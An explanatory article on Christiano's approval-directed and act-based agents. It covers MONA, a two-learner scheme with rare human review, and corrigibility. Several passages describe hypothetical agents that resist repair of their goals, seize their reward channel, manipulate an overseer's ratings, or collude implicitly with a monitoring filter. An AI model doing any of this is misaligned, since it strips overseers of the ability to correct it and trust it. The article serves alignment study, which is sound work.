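# Approval-directed and act-based AI agents

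## What problem were approval-directed agents meant to solve?

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes whichever action it expects a human overseer would rate most highly after long consideration. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later pioneered training AI systems from human feedback, proposed the design in his December 2014 post *Approval directed agents*. He contrasted it with goal-directed agents, which choose actions by how well the expected consequences serve an objective. Most thinking about AI safety at the time was about how to give goal-directed machines agreeable goals. Christiano suspected that this focus had partly obscured the larger aim of safe and useful behavior, and he thought it was an open question whether that aim required goals at all.

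In April 2012 Christiano published a precise but wildly impractical definition of a goal for a powerful AI. His post on approval-directed agents followed on 1 December 2014. He developed the idea until 2016 on a blog called "ai-control", where he came to treat approval-directed agents as one kind of act-based agent, meaning an agent guided by what a user would want it to do next. In November 2018 the post reappeared on the forum LessWrong, in a series on iterated amplification, his scheme for building more capable overseers. In 2014 he had doubted that a blind search over possible programs could produce an approval-directed agent. In notes added to the republished post, he retracted this and said he thought it probably could, even with gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks.

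### Goals, utilities and rewards

The textbook picture of a goal-directed agent comes from decision theory. A designer writes a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

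A hypothetical robot carries parcels around an office building and can take either the stairs or a ramp. On the stairs, it arrives on time nine times in ten, but one time in ten it falls and hurts somebody. The ramp is safe, but the parcel always arrives late. The owner gives 10 points to a delivery on time, 6 to a late one and −50 to a fall. The expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 for the stairs and 6 for the ramp, so the robot takes the ramp.

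In reinforcement learning, an agent arrives at such behavior by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every situation, so that the total reward goes up. Later rewards usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes

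r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies three steps ahead is worth 7.29 now. An agent with γ close to 1 will put up with a long stretch of poor rewards for the sake of a large one at the end, while an agent with γ = 0 attends to the immediate reward alone.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) distinguishes a reward, which is a signal the agent receives, from a utility function, which ranks states of the world. A reinforcement learner whose only goal is expected reward may therefore "wirehead", seizing control of its reward signal and neglecting the task. The paper is concerned with advanced machines that would instead have a utility function, and with how hard it is to write a good one. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the main methods for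 training language models on human judgments still rest on the assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well, so that a developer can get aligned behavior by optimizing it.

### Why a slightly wrong goal is dangerous

Suppose the owner of the parcel robot forgets about falls and leaves their value at zero. The stairs now score 9 and the ramp 6, so the robot takes the stairs every time, and on one trip in ten it knocks somebody down. The harm comes from one missing entry in a table, not from faulty arithmetic or ill will.

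When an agent has only two routes to choose from, a function that leaves something out can do only limited damage. A stronger optimizer considers far more options, including some that score very well on the written function and very badly on everything the designer left out. A search for the highest score tends to find exactly those options, so greater ability makes the error worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's stock example is a superintelligent machine that ruins the world in the course of making paperclips, which is its goal. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) retells Bostrom's larger story, in which a machine about as intelligent as people designs a smarter one, which designs a smarter one still, and there is no special reason to expect the last in the line to share any human values.

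This error would matter less if people could repair it afterwards. Suppose an engineer notices the injuries and wants to restore the missing −50. After the repair, the robot will use the ramp, which earns 6 points per delivery under its current function, 3 fewer than it gets now. If the robot can foresee the repair and has some way to prevent it, expected-utility maximization favors preventing it. An office robot can do neither, and the argument applies only to systems that can do both.

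Armstrong (2015) made the point more generally in *Motivated Value Selection*. Learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values, and these affect how willing it is to accept new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. He also showed that this problem can be avoided, reporting a full solution for an agent that holds a probability distribution over utility functions, though he added that this format might be too restrictive. The simplest goal-directed agents therefore resist correction unless someone designs them not to.

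Besides choosing the wrong goal, a designer can make other mistakes that a sophisticated agent might never correct by itself. *Approval directed agents* lists a bad theory of how to make decisions, bad prior probabilities (the beliefs an agent starts from before it has evidence), and a bad attitude towards infinite quantities. Much of the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the theory of rational agents, dealt with problems of this kind, on the view that nobody could even describe what they wanted a machine to do without solving them.

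In the same month as Christiano's post, Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) used two goals to sum up the problem. The first, "Calculate as many digits of π as possible", is fairly easy to program but unlikely to be safe in a superintelligence. The second, "Implement the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind", is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. It might well turn out favorably, but it is "currently far beyond our ability to code".

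### Describing the good indirectly

One response is for the designer to specify how to find out what is good, rather than write down the right values. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. He argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that people may not know what they truly want or what is right, and that their present understanding is probably deeply flawed, so "we would delegate some of the cognitive work" to the machine.

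A related approach has the AI learn values from evidence. *Superintelligence 21*, a post written in early 2015 for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains it with the example of an owner who occasionally calls an action "friendly". A reinforcement learner would come to seek the word itself, as often as possible and by any means. A value learner would treat the word as evidence of a hidden quality that it cares about, so it would gain nothing by tricking the owner into saying "friendly", which would only make the evidence less reliable. One participant in the group did not believe in this difference, arguing that the owner's remarks create the training examples, so a learner that predicts its examples well has every reason to conclude that extorted praise counts too. Another replied that this follows only if the AI thinks the remark causes an action to be good. If it thinks the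 owner makes the remark because the action is good, extortion is useless. Each argument is right under its own assumption, and the difficulty is making sure that training gives the AI the second view.

Christiano's 2012 proposal went around the learning problem by means of a definition. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, specified a goal in roughly these steps:

1. Take detailed data about one real person, and define a virtual person as the simplest mathematical system that would produce those data.
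2. Describe an environment in which this virtual person has vast computing power, can make copies of himself, and can reflect for as long as he needs, perhaps for centuries.
3. Let the AI's utility function be whatever the virtual person reports at the end.

The AI would estimate the result of the simulation, so nobody would have to run it. A person can similarly make a fair guess at what a sensible friend would conclude after thinking something through. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay on a personal blog, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is a definite quantity although no one can calculate it. In the notation of Christiano's later *Indirect decision theory*, U(w) is how good he would judge a world w to be after idealized reflection, and the AI maximizes the expected value of U(w).

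Christiano did not consider the scheme an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. But to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal that is "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions does not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

The blog essay's objections show how low that bar is. Somebody must choose which person to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long, and each choice could alter the result. For example, people reason worse when they are hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but their capacity to suffer is part of what grounds their sympathy for others, which is a reason to include it. These choices would matter less if nearly every starting point led to the same conclusions. The essay accepts that this could happen but rejects risking the future on it. Its more serious objection is that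 if the long reflection settles on a function slightly different from the right one, a powerful optimizer of that function may produce a world very different from the one intended. The scheme's guess is far better informed than a designer's, but it is exposed to the same optimization pressure that made a missing table entry dangerous.

### From whole futures to single actions

Christiano was dissatisfied for a different reason. In 2014 he still thought indirect normativity included the most credible proposals for defining a powerful agent's goals, but he found the scale of judgment it required impractical. An overseer who rates outcomes has to be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe. In *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, he noted that this future may last billions of years and contain societies as strange to people now as the present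 would be to the first farmers. To judge it well, a person would have to learn more than humanity yet knows, become radically wiser, and settle every open question about what is worth valuing.

It is also unclear whether a person would still be a good guide after thinking for a very long time. *Approval directed agents* raises the possibility that the person's priorities would change, either because they had thought for so long or because they discovered they were inside a thought experiment. They might care less about the real world, or become convinced that they live in a simulation. A few hours of thought under normal conditions carry much less of that risk. The systems that people were likely to build soon also would not need to weigh the fate of the universe.

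Christiano therefore replaced U(w), the worth of a world, with V(a), how good the human overseer would consider action a to be, upon reflection. A sensible overseer would still think about where actions lead, but would need to know less to judge them. The overseer must know everything the AI knows, "and nothing more". In Christiano's example, an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer must find out where the diamond is to rate the outcome correctly, but can rate the action well enough to guide the AI by working out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think.

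People might be able to meet that standard in practice, perhaps with help from AI assistants. If they can, their verdicts can serve as examples for supervised learning, which fits a system to labeled cases, and the plan becomes "something we could literally build today" instead of a definition that nobody can compute. Developers could also start with a simple agent and a simple overseer, then improve both together.

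The change left some problems unsolved. A designer still has to specify who "the operator" is and what "upon reflection" means. *Abstract approval-direction* responds to the objection that the approach only hides the hard part of AI control in the definition of V or the machinery that maximizes it. Christiano answered that a goal-directed design has to solve the same problems, and that the theory of rational agency would not help much with either. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers goal-directed agents, but it offers little to someone who doubts that anybody can build either kind safely. Christiano also thought that maximizing the expected value of U(w) might turn out to be a very useful principle for organizing a whole system, and he was unsure whether a rule about actions would work as well.

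Making an agent approval-directed may make it safer but less capable. Christiano called the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both of them, so the less capable of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Suppose Arthur is in charge of the parcels. If Hugh forgets to write down that falls are bad, little harm follows, because he would rate the stairs lower as soon as he considered them. But if Arthur finds a third route that is quicker than the stairs and as safe as the ramp, for reasons Hugh could not follow however long he thought, Arthur won't use it. And if Hugh would conclude, after all his thinking, that the stairs are safe, Arthur will take them, even if Arthur's own estimate of the danger is correct.

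## How does an approval-directed agent choose an action?

Arthur follows a short rule. For each action open to him, he estimates the rating Hugh would give it if Hugh considered it at length. He then takes the action with the highest estimate. If R(a) stands for Hugh's rating of action a, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is

a* = argmaxₐ E[R(a)]

E[R(a)] is the expected rating of action a, which Arthur calculates just as a goal-directed agent calculates expected utility. "Argmax" means the action with the highest expected rating. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 70% chance that Hugh would rate an action 0.9 and a 30% chance that he would rate it 0.2. The expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, so Arthur prefers this action to one that Hugh would certainly rate 0.6.

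The ratings are hypothetical. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano pictures Hugh relaxing on the beach while many agents like Arthur act on their predictions of what he would say. Because Hugh doesn't have to do the rating, the rule can use the ratings he would give if he had more time, computing power and assistants. It can also cover decisions too small for anyone to bother rating. For example, if Hugh rates only a chess program's final moves, the program plays the moves he thinks are good, some of which are bad. If he instead rates each choice about which line of play to examine next, billions of sensible small choices may add up to a player much stronger than Hugh.

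Prediction is also necessary in practice. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, points out that one person on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. No company could hire enough people to inspect that many plans for a workforce of AI systems, so any real version of Arthur needs a learned substitute for Hugh.

### Rating an action, rating its results, and adding up ratings

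Scoring an agent's actions in a way that resembles this rule can still produce a different kind of agent. Suppose Arthur drafts an email asking a supplier for a discount. Hugh can read the draft and judge whether sending it is a good idea, or he can wait a week and score the email by whether the price came down. In either case, Arthur might choose each action to maximize that action's own score, or to maximize the total of that score and all later ones. In the strictest version of approval-direction, Hugh scores the draft before Arthur sends it, and Arthur tries to maximize only that score.

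Two formulas make the difference between one score and a total precise. They come from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind on a training method closely related to Christiano's rule. Let sᵢ be the situation at step i, aᵢ the action, r the reward and γ the discount factor. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

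whereas MONA maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer's foresight replaces the sum over future steps, which is dropped as if γ were set to zero. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" because training optimizes only the current step's score, while the overseer considers later steps when giving that score. Farquhar and colleagues note that, in practice, a designer may ask for one score that covers both terms. This score is very close to R(a), although Arthur predicts ratings and compares them, while MONA trains a policy until it tends to produce actions that score well.

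For example, suppose a robot has three hours and can deliver one parcel an hour, earning a reward of 0.6 each time. It can instead spend the first hour clearing boxes out of a corridor, which earns 0.1 but makes later deliveries faster, so that each earns 1. With no discounting, delivering throughout earns 1.8 and clearing the corridor first earns 2.1, so ordinary reinforcement learning favors clearing. An agent that considers only the immediate reward compares 0.6 with 0.1 and never clears the corridor. Under MONA, an overseer who can see that clearing will improve two later deliveries by 0.4 each adds 0.8 to its score. Clearing then scores 0.9 and delivering scores 0.6, so the robot clears the corridor first.

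If the overseer doesn't see the point of clearing the corridor, he adds nothing and the robot keeps delivering, even though clearing would have been better. He also adds nothing if later rewards would rise because the robot had blocked a sensor rather than made a path. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish between clearing the corridor and blocking the sensor, since both raise later rewards and it uses only those rewards.

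The second formula works as intended only if the approval does not depend on what people observe after the action. Farquhar and colleagues otherwise allow almost any source of approval, including a hand-written function, a model trained on human preferences, human scores, another AI, a prediction market or a whole research project. The restriction is needed because an overseer who waits for the results will give credit to an early step that set up a good-looking result. The agent then has a motive to set up such results, although the formula no longer contains future rewards.

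Christiano's first post was looser on this point than the 2025 version. It lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources Hugh might hypothetically draw on when he rates an action. Arthur would still choose each action only for that action's rating, but the rating could depend on how things turned out.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) classifies agent designs by what the agent consults when it plans. A standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will receive and acts to maximize that prediction. An observation-utility agent judges its plans with its current utility function, so it gains nothing by editing the function. An approval-directed agent maximizes a human's approval of each individual action and does not plan for the highest approval overall. Byrnes describes the last two designs as using the same trick. In an approval-directed agent, the human overseer,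 Hugh, evaluates the plan as he is today, before any brainwashing, so he would disapprove of a plan to brainwash him.

### Three ways of defining approval

A program can't maximize "what Hugh would say" until someone specifies what those words refer to. Christiano set aside the question of how to build an intelligent machine by assuming a black box that supplied the intelligence. He then asked how a programmer would connect approval to the box, given what the box could do.

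The easiest box to work with answers questions in ordinary language and can assign a probability to any sentence. The programmer describes Hugh, the overseer, as someone who understands the situation and can spend a few hours judging action a, then asks the box which score between 0 and 1 he would settle on. The program repeats this query for every action and takes the one with the highest expected answer. The programmer can improve the overseer by changing the description in the question, for instance by giving Hugh a week and a team of engineers. This was a thought experiment in 2014. Today's language models will answer a question of this form, but nothing guarantees that the answer matches what Hugh would really say.

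The box at the other extreme understands only mathematics. This "math intuition module", as Christiano calls it, assigns probabilities to perfectly precise statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x", including statements that no one has the computing power to check. It has no concept of a person or of approval, so the programmer must supply an algorithm whose output is Hugh's considered rating. Christiano's 2012 scheme, in which a virtual person reflects in a simulated environment, was a definition of this kind. He was hesitant about such definitions but found it promising that the approach made any headway in such an extreme case.

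He expected real systems to fall in between, sharing some human concepts with their programmers and lacking others. How much the missing concepts matter depends on how exact the definition of approval has to be. If a slightly wrong definition still leads to reasonable actions, the programmer can rely on rich but fuzzy concepts instead of having to build everything out of logic.

The third box can only learn from examples. It takes pairs of inputs and outputs, f(x) = y, and predicts the output for a new input. Christiano was less comfortable here, because the examples themselves have to define approval. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two series. One is observation[T], what his sensors report at time T. The other is approval[T](a), the rating that belongs to action a at time T. He then runs a loop:

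1. At time T, Arthur works out the expected value of approval[T](a) for each action a and takes the action for which it is highest.
2. The clock moves on by one, and Arthur records observation[T+1].
3. If Hugh likes, he enters a value for approval[t](a′), where t can be any time and a′ any action.
4. Arthur updates his model with whatever has come in and starts again.

Hugh's labels are optional. At time 40 he can label something from time 12, and he can label an action that Arthur considered but did not take. Most entries in the approval series are never filled in, and Arthur acts on his guess about what they would contain.

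Christiano compares this Arthur with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximizing agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. It would eventually learn that its reward is whatever appears on a certain input channel, and would try to control that channel. A clever enough Arthur would likewise learn that approval[T](a) means whatever Hugh later types in. Yet Christiano writes that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

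Whether Arthur, the agent, picks an action because it inflates the ratings of Hugh, his overseer, depends on how he compares his options. In Christiano's example, action X causes Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. Suppose Hugh would normally give X 0.6 and Y 0.7. After X raises his ratings, he would give them 0.8 and 0.9. A reward maximizer compares the reward it would receive from taking each action, 0.8 for X and 0.7 for Y, and picks X. Arthur instead predicts Hugh's ratings of both actions using a single set of beliefs about the state Hugh will be in. If p is the probability that Hugh's ratings will have gone up, the expected ratings are 0.6 + 0.2p for X and 0.7 + 0.2p for Y. Y is 0.1 higher whatever p is, so Arthur picks Y.

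The argument works because X raises every rating equally. An action that changed the order of Hugh's ratings would be a harder case, because Arthur's choice would then depend on what he expects Hugh to have become, and therefore on what he expects himself to do. Christiano mentions this dependence in passing. He thought the design was much better than AIXI but still would not have used it where the stakes were high. One improvement he suggested was to give Arthur other facts about approval besides the labels, so that the definition fell between a set of examples and an explicit formula. By 2018 he had in mind systems that learn almost entirely by gradient descent, and learning from examples is the closest match for those.

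### The bridge, and how Hugh should rate

All three definitions let Hugh decide what number to give. The obvious policy is to rate one action above another if he expects better consequences from it. In a simple environment, he can give the best action 1 and everything else 0. If Arthur knows exactly what Hugh will say, those two ratings are enough, because Arthur does what Hugh would have told him to do. Usually Arthur doesn't know, and the values between 0 and 1 exist to deal with his uncertainty.

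Christiano uses the example of a bridge to show what can go wrong. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across it. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose the alternative is a slow but perfectly safe detour. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other, crossing has a 0.99 probability of being the best action. Its expected rating is therefore 0.99, against 0.01 for the detour, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. He would still cross if the chance of collapse were 49%, because an all-or-nothing scale makes him take whichever action is most likely to be best. The ratings don't reflect that crossing a bridge that collapses is far worse than taking an unnecessary detour.

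One remedy is for Hugh to rate each outcome by how good or bad it is. Suppose, for illustration, that he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for the detour and 0 for a collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, but the detour now gets 0.995, so Arthur takes it. In general, if Hugh rates the detour at 1 − c, Arthur crosses only when he puts the chance of collapse below c, which here is half of one percent. This remedy requires Hugh to judge how bad the outcomes are relative to each other. If he thinks a collapse is a million times as bad as the delay, he has to give the detour about 0.999999. If he carelessly gave it 0.98, Arthur would cross the bridge.

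The other remedy is to give the gamble itself a low rating. Hugh rates crossing highly only if Arthur crosses knowing that the bridge is safe. Otherwise he gives a rating of 1 to whichever action was best *ex ante*, on the evidence available beforehand. Since Arthur has a 1% doubt about the bridge, Hugh rates the detour 1 and crossing 0, even if Hugh knows that the bridge would have held. Christiano's example of the diamond and the two boxes, in *Abstract approval-direction*, relies on the same standard.

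| How Hugh rates | Crossing | Detour | What Arthur does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best, 0 for the other | 0.99 | 0.01 | Crosses |
| By how good each outcome is | 0.99 | 0.995 | Takes the detour |
| 1 for the best action on Arthur's evidence, 0 for the other | 0 | 1 | Takes the detour |

Christiano says Hugh should probably do both, and the two methods do make up for each other's weaknesses. If Hugh rates actions by their outcomes, he doesn't need to know what Arthur was thinking, but he has to get the relative sizes of the ratings right. Judging Arthur by the evidence Arthur had allows less precise ratings, but Hugh must know what that evidence was, and he will get this wrong if he can't follow Arthur's reasoning. Hugh can combine the methods by rating crossing at 0.99 and the detour at 0.995, which are the values of the two actions to someone who shares Arthur's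 doubts. Christiano notes that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities he is considering.

Arthur could also call Hugh and ask. If the call takes a minute and Hugh rates that action 0.999, it beats both other options. Christiano recommends that in high-stakes settings Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur already knows the right answer. An agent with that habit will also call when it wrongly believes it knows the answer.

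### An algorithm with two learners

The loop with observation[T] and approval[T](a) describes what Arthur should compute, but it doesn't explain where the ratings come from or who has time to give them. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a later post by Christiano on the explanatory website Arbital, fills this gap. It takes a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm as given and builds the agent out of two copies, A and B. Learner A proposes actions. Learner B can object to them. Each time the system has to act, it goes through these steps:

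1. A outputs a proposed action, a, as a string of bits. With probability 99%, the system carries it out and moves on to the next decision.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases, B sees the decision and outputs a single bit, b. If b is 0, the system carries out the action and B gets a payoff of 0.
3. If b is 1, B has challenged the action. The system notifies the human operator and asks her to score both a and b.
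4. To help her decide, the operator can start up further approval-directed agents. These run the same steps, except that they never skip the second one, so B has a chance to challenge everything they propose.
5. The operator gives A a payoff of +1 if the proposal seems good and −1 if it doesn't. She gives B +1 if the challenge was appropriate and −1 if it wasn't.
6. The system goes back to the first step without having carried out the action, and A proposes again.

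Out of 10,000 decisions, about 100 reach B, and if B challenges one in ten of those, the operator has only ten to review. If B thinks the operator will agree with a challenge with probability q, the expected payoff from challenging is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and the payoff from keeping quiet is 0. B should therefore challenge whenever it thinks she is more likely than not to agree.

Unreviewed actions get no score and never enter the labeled training data. A therefore learns to propose the action that would score best if the operator reviewed it. A makes each proposal before the random draw, so it can't behave well only in the cases that somebody checks. A also gains nothing when B fails to challenge a proposal, since an unchallenged proposal has no effect on its training. But if B never challenges some type of bad action, no one ever corrects A on it directly.

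Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* also uses rare reviews. When the system needs human feedback, it consults a person at random, perhaps once in 100,000 times, and otherwise relies on a prediction of what the person would have said. Because the person's answer can arrive long after the decision, the "person" can be a slow-moving group or, at the extreme, an entire democracy.

In the two-learner system, the operator judges a description of the action and the system then discards the action, so her score can't reflect how it turned out. This satisfies the condition that Farquhar and colleagues later set for approval. But the lesson of the bridge still applies. Suppose the operator can find out whether the bridge is sound and gives A +1 whenever the proposed action would have turned out best, and −1 otherwise. Then proposing to cross is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 to A, proposing the detour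 is worth −0.98, and A learns to risk the crossing. If the operator can only give +1 or −1, she can't give a score like 0.995, so she has to judge the proposal on the evidence that A had. Christiano's summary of the scheme allows any score between −1 and +1, which would let her use both remedies.

A and B also need a description of their situation. For simplicity, Christiano assumes that both receive a complete one. The operator can then score forgetting part of the history or writing a note for later in the same way as any other action.

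The scheme depends on three hopes, which Arbital calls explicability, efficacy and soundness. Explicability is the hope that an AI can explain its choices nearly as well as it can make them or, more exactly, that it can learn good behavior from feedback on its explanations alone. Efficacy is the hope that the operator, with her assistants' help, can evaluate a proposal as if she were as clever as they are, even though all the direction must come from her, with no outside source of right answers. Soundness is the hope that the AI can't learn to produce proposals that are useless but immune to criticism, or that do damage when someone just looks at them. The operator can fix such weaknesses as she discovers them, as long as the first failure isn't a catastrophe.

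In an earlier version, Christiano included a safeguard that passed everything A and B produced through a slightly less intelligent filter, C, before the operator saw it. He dropped the filter when he realized that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, in which case C's limitations would guarantee nothing. He remarked that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

His demanding test of success was that if people can automate a task at cost c, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it for not much more than c, in a way the operator is happy with. For example, suppose somebody could train an AI that would design a rocket if a rocket were the best way to get more paperclips. It should then be possible to get the rocket from an approval-directed agent, without side effects the operator would object to.

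Christiano stressed that programmers could write the code straight away, which was unusual for a proposal meant to keep working as AI became more capable. The hard part was making A and B good enough. Rewarding a drone for flying well is much easier than training a system that can explain to a person why a particular motor command was right at a given moment. He expected a version built with the methods of the time to perform worse than the state of the art in most domains.

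## What is an act-based agent, and why was it expected to survive mistakes?

Arthur's rule is one of several ways to build an act-based agent. Christiano described two others in the same period, and he came to think that what they shared with approval-direction deserved more attention. All of them serve the user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what he wants done now as a means to whatever he wants in the end. Christiano credited the name "act-based" to Yudkowsky. The family has three members:

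- An approval-directed agent takes the action the user would most approve of.
- An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner works out what the user is trying to do at the moment and takes the actions he would prefer it to take.

Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* distinguishes two kinds of value learning. An ambitious value learner works out what a person wants in the very long run. If its user died tomorrow, it could carry on without him, and if humanity vanished, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. A narrow value learner learns smaller aims, such as fixing a particular bug without introducing new problems, or making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes the user would recognize as mistakes, but it doesn't replace his short-term aims with very different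 ones, even if those would serve his deeper values better.

The Tuesday appointment shows how the designs differ. Suppose Hugh, in London, wants a call with a colleague in New York, where it is five hours earlier. He is free at 9:00, 14:00 and 16:00 London time. He likes early calls, usually proposes 9:00 and tends to forget the time difference. The colleague's shared calendar, which Hugh rarely opens, shows that she will be on a train until 9:30 her time.

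An imitation learner proposes 9:00 because Hugh, forgetting the time difference, would have told it to, even though that is four in the morning for his colleague. An approval-directed agent predicts how Hugh would rate each slot after thinking about it. He would then remember the time difference and might rate 9:00 at 0.1, 14:00 at 0.9 and 16:00 at 0.8, so the agent proposes 14:00. A narrow value learner has inferred from Hugh's past arrangements that he doesn't want to put anyone out. It applies that aim to everything it knows, including the train, and proposes 16:00. Unlike these three agents, an ambitious value learner might cancel the call because it concluded that Hugh would be happier in another profession.

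These differences come mostly from how much thought and information each design assumes Hugh has. If Hugh checked the calendar before deciding, he would tell the imitation learner 16:00 and also rate 16:00 highest. The designs also overlap, because an imitator has to learn what Hugh is trying to achieve in order to copy him well in unfamiliar situations.

Christiano argued that some short-term aims have long-term effects, so a system with narrow aims could still use an ability to make much better long-term plans than any person. He could see why researchers might dismiss such aims, since helping only with appointments and bugs seems to leave that ability unused. But people also want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources, and better understand the world and their own wishes, and a narrow value learner can pursue all of this with as much ingenuity as it has. It never has to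 settle how people should weigh their own welfare against that of others, or which kinds of creatures deserve concern, questions on which people's answers are uncertain and often inconsistent. It does need a sound concept of something like "meaningful control", which is much harder to learn than a colleague's train times.

### Narrow, broad and considered preferences

Christiano used a chess move to show how many different things a preference can be about. From the narrowest to the broadest, a player may want:

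- to examine a particular line of play next
- to castle
- to keep the bishop
- to win the game
- to earn respect for a research team
- to live a fulfilling life

An act-based agent stays near the top of this list. Further down, the results arrive later, a person needs to know more to judge them, and the agent has fewer similar cases to learn from. Christiano could not say which of these changes mattered, exactly what "narrow" meant, or how far down the list mistakes stop being harmless. He therefore based his claim that act-based agents are robust on examples near the top, and had no theory of how far down it holds.

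The word "preference" also caused confusion, because a reader could take an act-based agent to be one that simply does what its user says. Christiano later explained that he meant short-term preferences on reflection, which are what a person would want to happen next if he had a long time to think about it. Reflection here is like the search in AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Its neural network quickly suggests a move, and the program then searches through many possible continuations before choosing a move. Both the quick suggestion and the search are about the next move.

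A short-term preference is about the near future, but the person forming it can look as far ahead as he likes. One reader worried that an agent serving short-term preferences would feed people candy, because they like the taste and avoid it only for their later health. But someone who thinks properly about what to eat this evening already takes his health into account, so he may well prefer vegetables.

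Another reason Christiano insisted on reflection was that he wanted these agents to respect people's wish to stay informed and in control, and a user often can't tell whether he is in control. An agent that went only by the user's statements could satisfy him by leaving him with a false impression. The drawback is that the agent has to estimate what the user would conclude on reflection, and it may overrule what he says based on that estimate.

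### Why mistakes should do little harm

Christiano argued that act-based agents would tolerate errors that could ruin a goal-directed agent. As a series of steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. If Hugh's ratings are careless or mistaken, Arthur's actions will be careless or mistaken too, but Arthur gains no aim that sets him against Hugh.
2. The designer fixes little in advance, so most mistakes remain open to repair.
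3. Even a vague model of people is enough to predict that they don't want an AI to kill, deceive or manipulate them.
4. An agent with a roughly right model will therefore ask Hugh what to do and won't manipulate his answer.
5. Hugh can then find the remaining errors and correct them, so it is enough for the designer to get the agent roughly right.

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano illustrated the point about careless ratings with an apathetic Hugh, who only glances at each proposal. If Hugh gives a good rating to any email that is polite and free of spelling mistakes, Arthur will send polite, correctly spelled emails that get nothing done. Arthur has no reason to hide this, so Hugh will soon notice, unless Hugh has been approving actions that conceal the problem. By contrast, the parcel robot whose owner forgot about falls would have a reason to prevent the repair if it could.

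Christiano thought an approval-directed agent would probably also cope if it reasoned badly about the right overseer, or if its designer got the whole rating process wrong. If Arthur turned out to be smarter than Hugh expected, the wasted ability would be a serious problem, but one people could fix by trial and error.

Apathy is a mild error, though. It lowers the quality of all Hugh's ratings, so an agent that follows them does poor work. An error that gives one terrible action the top rating is much more dangerous, because Arthur's rule makes him take that action.

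Mistakes in Arthur's design were expected to be repairable because, unlike a goal-directed agent, he has few fixed commitments. When something unforeseen happens, he does what Hugh would most approve of in that situation, so nobody has to decide in advance how he should respond. If Hugh approves, Arthur can change his reasoning, his overseer and the way he makes decisions, and can even stop being approval-directed. He will also look for flaws in his own design if Hugh wants him to. His one remaining commitment is to Hugh's judgment, so he will make a harmful change to his design if Hugh would approve of it.

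Even a vague model of people is enough for an agent of any of the three designs to reject an action that would kill its user. The agent can guess that the user wouldn't approve of the action, wouldn't choose it himself, and wouldn't find that it served his current aims, and each guess rules the action out for one of the designs. For the outcome to be bad, a developer would have to misunderstand human wishes very seriously or, more likely in Christiano's view, get the underlying framework wrong. He pictured the right interpretation of human preferences as lying in a "massive crater" of interpretations that are good enough. He expected an agent that started anywhere in the crater to ask its user what to do, and the answers to eventually lead it to the right interpretation.

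### Would such an agent accept correction?

Christiano developed the last steps of this argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). In his broad sense, an AI is corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes, keeps them informed, helps them make better decisions and clarify what they want, and leaves them in effective control. It must also help ensure that their AI systems keep doing these things. He claimed that an act-based agent that actually follows its user's preferences will be corrigible if the user wants it to be.

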